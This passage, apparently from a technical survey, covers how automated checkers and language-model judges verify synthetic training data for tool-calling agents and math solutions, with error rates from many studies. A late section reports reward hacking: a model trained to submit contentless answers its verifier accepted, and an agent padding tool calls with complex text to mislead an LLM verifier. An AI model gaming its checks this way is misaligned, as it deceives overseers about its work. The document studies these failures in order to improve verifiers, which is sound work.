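Iskander and colleagues made an early attempt at automated checking, using ChatGPT to look for six kinds of fault in two 2023 datasets, ToolLLM's and ToolAlpaca's. One kind is an argument value that the request doesn't support. In one example, a user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded call passes "San Francisco", which is invented in the same way as the product number KT-130. The check flagged wrong or missing values in 47.9% of ToolLLM's examples and 33.1% of ToolAlpaca's.

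The researchers also labelled 50 examples from each dataset by hand to test the check. In ToolLLM's data, the check found 92% of the examples with faulty values, but only 63% of its flags were correct. In ToolAlpaca's, it found 80%, and 74% of its flags were correct. These figures allow a rough correction:

$$\text{true error rate} \approx \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision of flags}}{\text{recall of errors}}$$

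This gives about 33% for ToolLLM and 31% for ToolAlpaca. Both figures could be far off because there are so few hand labels, but the apparent gap between the two datasets, which came mostly from the checker's false alarms, largely disappears.

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) had people rate 100 examples each from ToolACE and APIGen, with the dataset names removed. Rules and a language model had already filtered both datasets. The annotators checked whether each request was specific enough, whether it was coherent, whether the available tools could fulfil it, and whether the argument values were right. The average score was 0.902 for ToolACE (95% confidence interval 0.869 to 0.928) and 0.797 for APIGen (0.755 to 0.834).

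APIGen's average of 0.797 means that about 81 of 400 ratings were negative, not that 79.7% of its examples are sound. The number of faulty examples could be anywhere from 21 of the 100, if the negative ratings were concentrated in as few examples as possible, to 81, if each fell on a different example. For ToolACE, the range is 10 to 39. The confidence intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they match a calculation that treats the four ratings of an example as independent.

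These ratings show that many faults survived filtering, but they don't measure how well the filters worked, because nobody rated the rejected examples. ToolACE may have scored higher because its filter was better or because its generator made fewer mistakes.

In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 1,777 trajectories of agents using desktop programs. They took a run that people had checked, stopped it at a screen with many options and gave the agent a new task from there. A language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then judged whether the agent had completed the new task. People judged 100 of the trajectories without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 87% (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%).

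Wei and colleagues call this figure the verifier's accuracy, but it is probably its precision. They drew the sample "after verification", and an appendix describes the 100 trajectories as "automatically verified", which suggests that the verifier had accepted all of them. This isn't certain, because they don't report how many were accepted and how many were rejected. If all 100 were accepted, people judged 13 of them to be failures, and the full dataset would contain about 230 such trajectories, with a confidence interval of about 140 to 370. Wei and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to minor, borderline cases. The audit doesn't estimate how many good trajectories the verifier rejected.

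The verifier's task was also easier than usual, because the pipeline changes the request to match what the agent did. If the agent chooses font size 19 when the task asked for 20, a model can change the task to ask for 19. This is harmless for font sizes, since either request is reasonable, but it would not be harmless if the agent had refunded the wrong amount.

### Checking one model against another

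*From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) has no human labels. It describes training data for agents that delegate work to other agents and decide which files and tools each one may use. A language-model judge kept 2,871 of the 4,413 generated trajectories, or 65%. The most common reason for rejection was a wrong or incomplete result, with 895 cases. The judge also rejected 431 trajectories in which the agent had not really followed the intended method, 385 that seemed unnatural and 129 in which an agent opened a protected file. Some trajectories failed for several reasons.

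The judge was GLM-5.2, which also wrote the tasks and carried them out. To test its verdicts, the team gave GPT-6 Sol 100 trajectories from the unfiltered set, with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 91%. If GPT-6 Sol also accepted about 65% of the runs, chance agreement would be about 55% and kappa about 0.8, so chance would not explain the result. This suggests that replacing one judge with the other would not change the dataset very much.

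The 91% agreement between the two models is weak evidence of how often the judge is right. On each of the nine trajectories where the models disagreed, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least 4.5%. It could be much higher, because both models can be wrong about the other 91. Shared errors are a serious possibility because both models read the same evidence under the same criteria. If the instructions omitted some kind of unnecessary file access, both models would probably let it through. The sample was well chosen because it included runs that the filter would reject. Human labels for the same 100 trajectories would have given estimates of both precision and recall.

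Two models can help people decide what to label. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently examine 150 trajectories with recorded benchmark verdicts. The models classified each recorded failure as a real agent failure, a good run that the checker rejected, a broken task, or a case with unclear evidence. They disagreed about the verdict or the category on 74 trajectories, far more often than the two judges in *From Procedures to Permissions*, which only had to accept or reject.

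Two groups of people then labelled all 74 of these trajectories and 30 of the 76 on which the models had agreed. Errors that both models made could be detected only in those 30. For the remaining 46, the researchers relied on the models' shared answer.

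## Tests with deliberately inserted errors

Human labels take a long time to collect, and experts sometimes get them wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by inserting errors themselves. They take a run they know is correct, change one thing, and see whether the checker flags the error. Software engineers have used this method, called mutation testing, to evaluate test suites since the 1970s. The labels are exact because the researchers know what they changed and where, and each faulty run can be compared with its correct original. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes agents make.

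### A support desk with 300 known faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, September 2026) applies this method to agents, using the simulated refund desk from the earlier example. The desk has seven tools and six kinds of case: the customer is due a full refund, the customer is due a refund minus a restocking fee, the refund period has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the customer has already had a refund. A fixed script handles each case correctly, which gives 100 clean runs. To create a faulty run, a program edits one step of the script and replays the calls, so the tools' responses fit the edited run. There are 50 runs with each of six faults.

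The rule-based checker has eight rules, including those described earlier on where values come from and checking eligibility before a refund. The main model-based verifier is Qwen2.5 14B, which has 14 billion parameters. One version sees only the request and the reply, while another sees every step and is prompted to check each one against the written procedure. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the same prompt as the second version.

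| Inserted fault | Eight rules | 14B, reply only | 14B, every step | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% |
| Refunds without an eligibility check | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
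| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| **All faulty runs flagged** | 66.7% | 61.3% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| **Clean runs flagged** | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

The rules missed every instance of two faults because no rule required the policy lookup or checked the reply. The 14B judge that checked every step missed two early stops and 41 of the 50 invented promises but caught all the other inserted errors.

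If a developer used these checkers to filter the 400 runs, the rules would keep the 100 clean runs and 100 faulty ones. The step-checking judge would keep the clean runs and 43 faulty ones, and adding the rules would remove only two more. The rules take almost no time, though, and running them first would halve the number of runs the judge has to check, at about 10 seconds each. A filter based on the 8B judge would keep only three runs, all with invented product numbers.

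### Why recall alone misleads

Recall here means the share of faulty runs that a checker flags. The 8B judge has the highest recall in the table, but its results on the clean runs show that it is useless. The reply-only judge's recall is also misleading, though less obviously. It flagged 74% of the runs that skipped the eligibility check, but it can't detect that fault because skipping the check doesn't change the reply.

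The 74% reflects how often the judge flags refunds in general. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. An agent can skip the check before a refund only when it pays one, so this fault always appears in runs that the judge tends to flag anyway.

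Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its own clean original. Paired discrimination is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{fault only}} - n_{\text{clean only}}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $n_{\text{fault only}}$ counts the pairs in which the checker flags only the faulty run, and $n_{\text{clean only}}$ counts those in which it flags only the clean one. This equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their originals flagged. A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker that can't tell the two apart scores 0. In the notation of the precision formula, $\Delta$ is $a-b$ for the runs in the test.

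The step-checking 14B judge scored 0.83, the rules 0.60, the reply-only judge 0.16 and the 8B judge −0.01. The reply-only judge's score came entirely from early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply.

Recall can also change when the runs and the prompt stay the same. After an update to the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from a range of 34% to 76% to a range of 20% to 26%. Its paired discrimination on those faults was zero before and after the update. The step-checking judge changed only eight verdicts.

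### Seeing the steps and checking them

The two 14B judges had different instructions and saw different information. To separate these effects, Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only whether the reply resolved the request. The model flagged all 100 improper refunds, but only 32 of the 50 invented product numbers and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. When the prompt told it to check each step, it flagged all 200. It flagged no clean runs with either prompt. A verifier therefore needs to see the steps, and its prompt should ask about them explicitly.

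Neither prompt made the judge catch invented promises reliably, although both included the rule that a reply may state only what the tools' responses support. In the original test, the judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. At least 39 of its explanations for these misses discussed the reply, and at least 11 mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The test used only four different promises. The judge caught an invented voucher all 8 times it appeared but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs, so its 18% recall depends heavily on how often the voucher appeared in the sample.

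Taking the majority of three verdicts didn't help. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

### A rule that copied the script

Mohammadi later added a ninth rule, which requires each run to call the same tools in the same order as the script that produced the clean runs. This rule caught all 50 runs that repeated the order lookup instead of fetching the policy, and flagged no clean runs.

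The rule did much worse on runs by a real agent. Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 cases under the same written procedure, and 47 of its runs passed the original eight rules and ended with the correct outcome. The ninth rule flagged 27 of those 47. The agent had escalated the case more than once in 25 of the flagged runs, escalated without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two. Some runs are counted more than once.

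Not all of these flags are clearly mistakes. The procedure requires an eligibility check before a refund, but doesn't explicitly require one before an escalation. A looser version of the rule, which allows extra calls, still flagged the 17 runs without the check. A developer would have to decide whether an agent should learn to escalate without it.

The ninth rule could not have flagged a clean run, because it describes the script that wrote them. Neither could the original eight, since every clean run satisfies them by design. Their 0% false-alarm rate is therefore no evidence that they would rarely reject good runs by an agent that works differently. The step-checking judge's result is more informative, but with only 100 clean runs, the judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

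### Inserted faults and an agent's own

The same 60 cases show how inserted faults can differ from natural ones. The agent failed in 13 cases, each time by stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13 runs. Mohammadi also ran the judge on the 50 inserted early stops in the same session, and it flagged 44. An inserted early stop always ends with the reply "I am looking into this and will get back to you", so the case is obviously unfinished. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved.

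This comparison is small, and the same model acted as agent and judge. The labels came from the rules and the final outcome, so they would miss wrong tool choices and invented promises. Still, the test set contained six types of fault in equal numbers, while stopping early was the only fault the rules found in the agent's runs. Overall recall on the test set is therefore a poor predictor of recall on an agent's output.

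Individual inserted errors can look realistic when they are designed to. *CORRECT* (2025) inserted errors into records of several agents working together, then showed people equal numbers of these and genuine failures. People judged 47.1% of the inserted errors to be genuine, but only 42.3% of the genuine ones. This does not show that the mix of inserted errors matches what agents produce.

*trajectory-judge* also covers only one simulated desk, and its two models are small and date from 2024. Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on plans for tool calls. All six reached only 77% to 82% agreement with a rule-based score on the hardest requests when they had no reference answer. Some of that disagreement comes from the score, which matched human judgments 92.7% of the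 time.

### Near misses on a desktop

At the refund desk, a program could insert faults by editing a list of calls, but for agents that work through a screen, researchers have to change what the screen shows. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentSynth* to test the verifier in their system for generating computer-use tasks and trajectories. The verifier lists the task's key requirements, selects the most relevant screenshots and judges whether the agent succeeded.

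The team started from successful runs that people had checked. They turned some into near misses, such as a file with an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder, and made harmless changes to others, such as resizing a window or opening extra tabs. The verifier wrongly accepted 12% of the near misses and correctly accepted 94% of the harmless variants. At those rates, filtering a pool in which 60% of runs are good would produce a training set in which 92% are good. The paper doesn't give the number of variants, so the margin of error is unknown.

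The harmless variants are valuable because only they would expose a verifier that catches all the near misses by rejecting every altered screen. An exact comparison of file names would also catch every almost correct name, but it can reject names that people would accept, as the rejected picture of Mount Huashan showed.

Xie and colleagues also compared the verifier with human judgments on 100 ordinary trajectories. Its verdict was correct 88% of the time, though with so small a sample the true figure is probably between 80% and 93%. The human judges agreed with one another reasonably well (kappa 0.74). The verifier's accuracy declined slightly on harder tasks. The verifier also estimates how much of a task the agent completed, and people gave higher scores to trajectories with higher estimates. Its accuracy was roughly the same on near misses as on ordinary trajectories, so the near misses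 don't seem to have been much harder for it.

### Damaged tool calls

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes nine ways to damage a correct trajectory. A judge compares the damaged version with the original and should prefer the original. Most of the changes are also within reach of a simple rule:

| Change to the trajectory | A rule that could find it |
|---|---|
| Insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist | Compare the call with the tools' definitions |
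| Remove a required argument | Compare the call with the tool's definition |
| Add a nonsense argument | Compare the call with the tool's definition |
| Alter an argument's value | Search the earlier text for the value |
| Swap one tool's name for another's | Require certain tools in a certain order |
| Remove an intermediate step | Require certain tools in a certain order |
| Alter a tool's response | Run the call again |
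| Stop halfway | Require a final action |
| Repeat steps | Forbid duplicate calls |

KC's *BabelJudge* defines separate scores for undefined tools and wrong arguments, but reports no results for these or any other agent test. It measures only ordinary text in four languages, where a judge with 7 billion parameters preferred the undamaged answer from 66.0% of the time in Swahili to 83.5% in Hindi. The paper offers a useful list of agent faults to test, but no evidence yet of how well models catch them.

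In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to insert faults into 42% of a dataset of 40,001 single-turn examples, mostly from APIGen's published data. They then asked leading models to clean the whole dataset. Some faults conflict with a tool's definition, such as a missing argument or a number stored as text. Others usually leave a valid call that is wrong for the request. For example, the program replaced a value with another of the same type or swapped in a different user's request. These less visible faults made up about half of the 21,717 changes.

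Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-3, then had to build a training set of up to 16,000 examples. They didn't know which examples were damaged and weren't allowed to read the data one example at a time, so they wrote programs and used a small model, Qwen3-4B, for bulk work. Each set was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose test score guided the next attempt.

| Training data | Score on the test used for feedback | Score on a separate test |
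|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the damaged data | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Sets built by the seven models | 80.8–82.0 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Data from before the damage | 81.7 | 60.2 |

The models recovered nearly all of the lost performance on the test that supplied the feedback, and between 41% and 84% on the separate test. Repeated feedback helped considerably, with the best set in a run scoring an average of 8.1 points higher than the first, but few developers can afford to retrain a model ten times to adjust a filter. Yuan and colleagues also let the models repair examples and write new ones, and they don't report how many faults remained. The experiment therefore shows that models can restore most of a damaged dataset's value by combining code with a small verifier, but it doesn't show which faults they found.

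### Correct values that judges reject

The tests so far mostly measure whether judges miss faults. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies false rejections by making a controlled change to what the judge sees. Judges were given a tool call with a correct value, such as an ID that the agent had copied from a list in an earlier tool response. In one version, the correct entry was second in the list. In the other, it was last, and the judge's copy of the response was cut off before reaching it. A wrong entry was visible in both versions.

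When the source was visible, four judges scored the correct value above a wrong one between 92% and 99.9% of the time. When the source was cut off, that fell to between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. In a further test, three of the judges received the full text, and their rates rose back to at least 98%. Shortening long tool responses to save tokens can therefore make a judge reject good runs and prefer bad ones. A program that searches the full record for the ID doesn't have this problem.

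Judges also made errors on some values even when nothing had been cut from their input. If a user doesn't mention an argument, the agent may correctly use the default in the tool's definition. Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. At that threshold, all seven judges accepted correct defaults less often than correct values from the conversation, by 14 to 51 percentage points. A rule-based checker can look up the default in the definition.

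Ma and colleagues had another model read the full history, without seeing the agent's value, and write a note for the judges stating what the value should be and where it comes from. With this note, the judges scored the correct value above a wrong one at least 98% of the time, even when its source was cut off. However, judges also tend to accept wrong values when given misleading evidence. When the researchers added excerpts that merely contained a wrong value, three of four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two.

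### Faults that rules catch and models miss

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026) gives the clearest comparison between the two kinds of checker. It applies Mohammadi's design to agents that read medical records and order tests and drugs, inserting 416 faults of eight types into correct runs. The rule-based checker checks details such as patient identity, doses and required laboratory tests. Six language models with 8 to 120 billion parameters read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and flag it by majority vote.

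| Inserted fault | Rules | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Claimed an order that was never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Ignored a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported a value from the record | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
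| **All faults** | 71% | 87% |

The rules did better on missing steps, missing actions and comparisons with recorded numbers. A program checks every required step on its list each time, while a model has to detect that something is absent. The models did better when a value was valid but had the wrong meaning. For example, a code for the wrong blood test is still a valid code, and the checker had no rule linking codes to tasks. Someone could write such a rule, and the benchmark's own grader, which has reference answers, caught every wrong code. Similarly, the models easily caught the repeated order lookup at the refund desk, which the rules missed until Mohammadi added a rule for it.

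The models flagged 6% of the clean runs on average, ranging from 1% to 14% by model. The rules flagged none because the study included only runs that had passed them. Although MedGemma is tuned for medicine, it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models and the rules caught all nine.

Rejecting a run when either the rules or a majority of the models flagged it caught 97% of the faults. If the rules and the majority made their mistakes independently, 3.8% of the faults (29% of 13%) would get past both, and about 3% actually did. For this set of faults, rules and models therefore shared no more mistakes than chance would produce, whereas language models on a panel share many mistakes with each other. The result depends partly on the mix of faults the study chose. The combination would miss more if there were more misreported values and fewer wrong codes.

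The rules and the models' majority vote both missed some misreported values. For every other type of fault, one or the other caught every case. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the models raised their paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that had wrongly passed a run, the model wrote in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. With a narrower prompt, the models could check only whether each reported value matches the record, and a program could then reject any run with a mismatch.

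## Checking mathematical reasoning and training against the checker

In mathematics, researchers can get reliable labels without inserting errors into solutions. The model makes its own mistakes, and each problem has a reference answer, so researchers can count a checker's errors over thousands of solutions. They only have to decide whether the model's answer is equivalent to the reference. This doesn't establish whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound, which is harder to judge.

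### Comparing final answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected two solutions to each problem. GPT-4o labelled whether each of the 8,000 final answers matched the reference. In a test on 1,000 answers, it agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators (kappa 0.93).

They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. About 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were correct. Recall, here the share of correct answers accepted, was lower:

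| Rule-based checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

The Verl checker, which mostly compares text, rejects 14% of correct answers. The paper's headline figure attributes this rate to rules in general, but the other two rule-based checkers reject 7% to 8% on average. In a typical false rejection, the reference gives an angle as π/4 and the model writes 45°. On a dataset of general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

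The Hugging Face checker also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers have more complicated forms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a language-model verifier accepted far more wrong answers from a strong solver than from a weak one. Switching to a better generator will therefore probably cause a rule-based checker to reject more good data and a language-model verifier to accept more bad data.

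In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured which differences in form cause the rejections. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of such an answer is an error, so nobody has to label the results. Xin also made rewrites that did change the meaning, to test for false acceptances. Four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts in total.

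| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Hugging Face library, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Hugging Face library, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

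A checker could reject a correct answer just because a full stop followed it. Automatically cleaning up the text before comparing it would prevent most of these errors. The two settings of the Hugging Face library gave different results for half of the answers, so a developer who reports only the library's name omits an important detail, the setting used.

The checker that compares numbers allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, but wrongly accepted all such answers once the correct answer reached 10,000. A check on account balances with a similar tolerance would accept a refund of $10,001 in place of $10,000.

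Real models don't produce these rewrites at the rates Xin used, so the percentages don't predict how much data a filter would lose. The Hugging Face library accepted 88% to 95% of correct answers in Huang and colleagues' tests. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried it on 250 problems with awkward answers, and it accepted 39%. A checker's recall depends heavily on the answers, so a developer has to measure it on the data they plan to filter.

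One remedy is to have a language model review only the answers that the rule rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker alone accepted 87.7% of correct answers (its recall) with 98.8% precision. When general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for this job, reviewed the rejected answers, recall rose to 97.6% and precision fell only to 98.0%.

Filters for agents usually do the reverse and send a judge the trajectories that passed the rules. Both arrangements make sense because the rules make different errors. A rule that compares mathematical answers mostly makes false rejections, so the rejected answers are worth rechecking, while rules for tool calls accept trajectories with skipped steps and invented promises. The rules for web agents made many false rejections and some false acceptances, so a developer might want a model to review both the rejected and the accepted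 trajectories.

### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. An answer check accepts this solution, and fine-tuning a model on it teaches the model that method.

Solutions that reach the correct final answer through a faulty step are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training examined solutions from 12 language models step by step. Among solutions with the correct final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to the competition problems in MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. The labels required three experts to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because they did not, so the figures leave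 out the most debatable cases.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Human annotators judged 152 of its 403 correct answers (38%) to rest on unsound reasoning. Some solutions generalized from a few cases, and others divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero. In a "Miracle Step", the solution goes wrong and then jumps to the right result. For example, a faulty equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct answer, x = 73.

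The model may have memorised some of these answers. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model recalling an answer and writing reasoning around it.

A filter that compares only final answers would keep all 403 solutions, and by the same labels its precision at selecting sound reasoning would be 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the reference answer and a description of the six common faults, approved 210 of the 251 sound solutions and 8 of the 152 unsound ones. Requiring its approval as well would raise precision to 96% but discard 16% of the sound solutions.

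Stronger models also produce unsound solutions. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the small model had used unsound reasoning for every correct answer. On these, people found faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both 2025 models. o4-mini's rate may be high partly because it often leaves out steps.

Mang and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning, replacing the answer check with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a rubric for each problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it. Among the solutions with correct answers that people examined, the number of sound ones rose from 251 to 304, while the number of unsound ones barely changed, from 152 to 153. The unsound share therefore fell only from 38% to 33%.

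The kinds of fault changed more. In a larger sample that Gemini judged, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, while slips that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. These counts exclude unsound solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric. Training pushes the model towards full marks, so the exclusion may exaggerate the improvement.

*PRIME* (2026) also reports that average accuracy rose when the reward required consistent reasoning as well as a correct answer. It rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

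### Verifying individual steps

A verifier that finds where a solution goes wrong lets a developer keep the good steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes data in which 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong, and about half of the steps in responses with wrong answers were right.

A step verifier, often called a process reward model, learns from solutions with a label on each step. People can write the labels, but this takes a lot of expert time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual automatic method, introduced by a project called Math-Shepherd. A model continues the solution $N$ times from step $t$, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer $v^*$:

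$$y_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_j = v^*]$$

Here $v_j$ is the final answer of continuation $j$. If six of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.75. Zheng and colleagues point out that the label depends on which model writes the continuations, and that a faulty step can get a high label because a model can still reach the right answer after it. In their data, this happens more often on harder problems.

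The *ProcessBench* test consists of 3,400 solutions. A verifier has to name the first faulty step or report that there is none. Its score combines its accuracy on faulty solutions, $A_f$, with its accuracy on correct ones, $A_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2A_f A_c}{A_f + A_c}$$

A verifier that approves everything scores 0, because $A_f$ is 0. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100.

| Verifier | Score |
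|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, with automatic labels (7B) | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 |
| GPRM, trained on inserted errors and hard examples (14B) | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these, gives its verifier two kinds of information that most step verifiers lack: its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later steps. Later steps help because a strange-looking step may be an experiment that the solver then drops or builds on. Including them cut the share of cases in which the verifier flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. A training filter always has the later steps because the trajectory is already complete.

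GPRM still trails o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. The gap between trained step verifiers and prompted general models is larger on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on leading models' solutions to open-ended problems from recent Olympiads, and counts every step that follows from a mistake as wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a score of 85.3 for GPT-5.4 on this benchmark, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. The best of the trained step verifiers that the benchmark's developers tested scored between 35 and 60.

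Finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 synthetic records of symbolic reasoning with 7 to 10 steps each. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the records. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. This matters if a developer wants to train on everything up to the first mistake, but less if the filter discards the whole record, because it can flag the wrong step and still be right to discard the record.

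Zhang and colleagues also tested GPRM on records of agents' errors without training it on any such records. It located the earliest error in 54.0% of the records, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt and 45.0% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1. Some skill at checking mathematics evidently carries over to agents, but a filter that cut trajectories at the step GPRM identified would cut nearly half of them in the wrong place.

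### When a model trains against its verifier

Filtering applies the verifier to attempts that already exist, while in reinforcement learning the verifier's scores also shape the next attempts. If the verifier gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, even if the model rarely produced it at first. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR problems with four versions of the reward. One used the Hugging Face checker alone, and in the other three, a small language model reviewed the answers the checker rejected. Precision and recall in the table come from the test on ordinary answers. The last column shows the trained model's best average score on six sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model averaged 41.0.

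| Reviewer of the rule's rejections | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| General model, 1.5B | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

Using the general model to reduce false rejections added 2.3 points. Fine-tuning it as a verifier made it better at judging answers the rule had rejected, but most of the 2.3-point gain disappeared. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped, and GPT-4o's grades began to diverge from it and later fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted.

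The researchers built the fine-tuning data from verdicts that matched GPT-4o's, so the verifier learned to agree with GPT-4o on ordinary answers. That agreement did not hold for the unusual answers that reinforcement learning produced.

Training against the same verifier hurt performance more on science questions. After about 200 steps, the verifier's reward exceeded GPT-4o's by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, down from 36.4% before training. Training with the rule alone raised the score to 41.4%.

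To measure this weakness directly, Huang and colleagues gave verifiers 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's acceptance rate for one kind from 21.7% to 35.0%. Size helped but wasn't enough. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of these answers on average, while a mathematical model of the same size accepted 12.0%. xVerify, a small verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted very few. When the researchers used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

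The general 1.5B model also accepted more than 20% of several kinds of bad answer, although the training run that used it went well. The researchers suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. A successful run is therefore limited evidence that the verifier is safe with a stronger model.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes how an agent learned to exploit the verifier for Meta's simulated phone. On search tasks, the agent filled its tool calls with increasingly complex text, which caused the verifier's language model to misjudge them. Meta stopped this by adding an extra check on messages.

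These results seem to conflict with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which bad attempts die out whenever the verifier accepts good attempts more often than bad ones. That theory uses a single acceptance rate for all bad attempts. Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of good attempts and rejects nearly all bad ones, but always accepts one rare kind of bad attempt. Its average acceptance rate for bad attempts is low, but the rare kind earns more reward on average than good attempts, so training favours it.

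*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, even if the verifier never changes. It also proves that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the errors the verifier accepts, so detecting them requires separate evidence of correctness, such as an audit of some answers. In the paper's experiments, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct responses.

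### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

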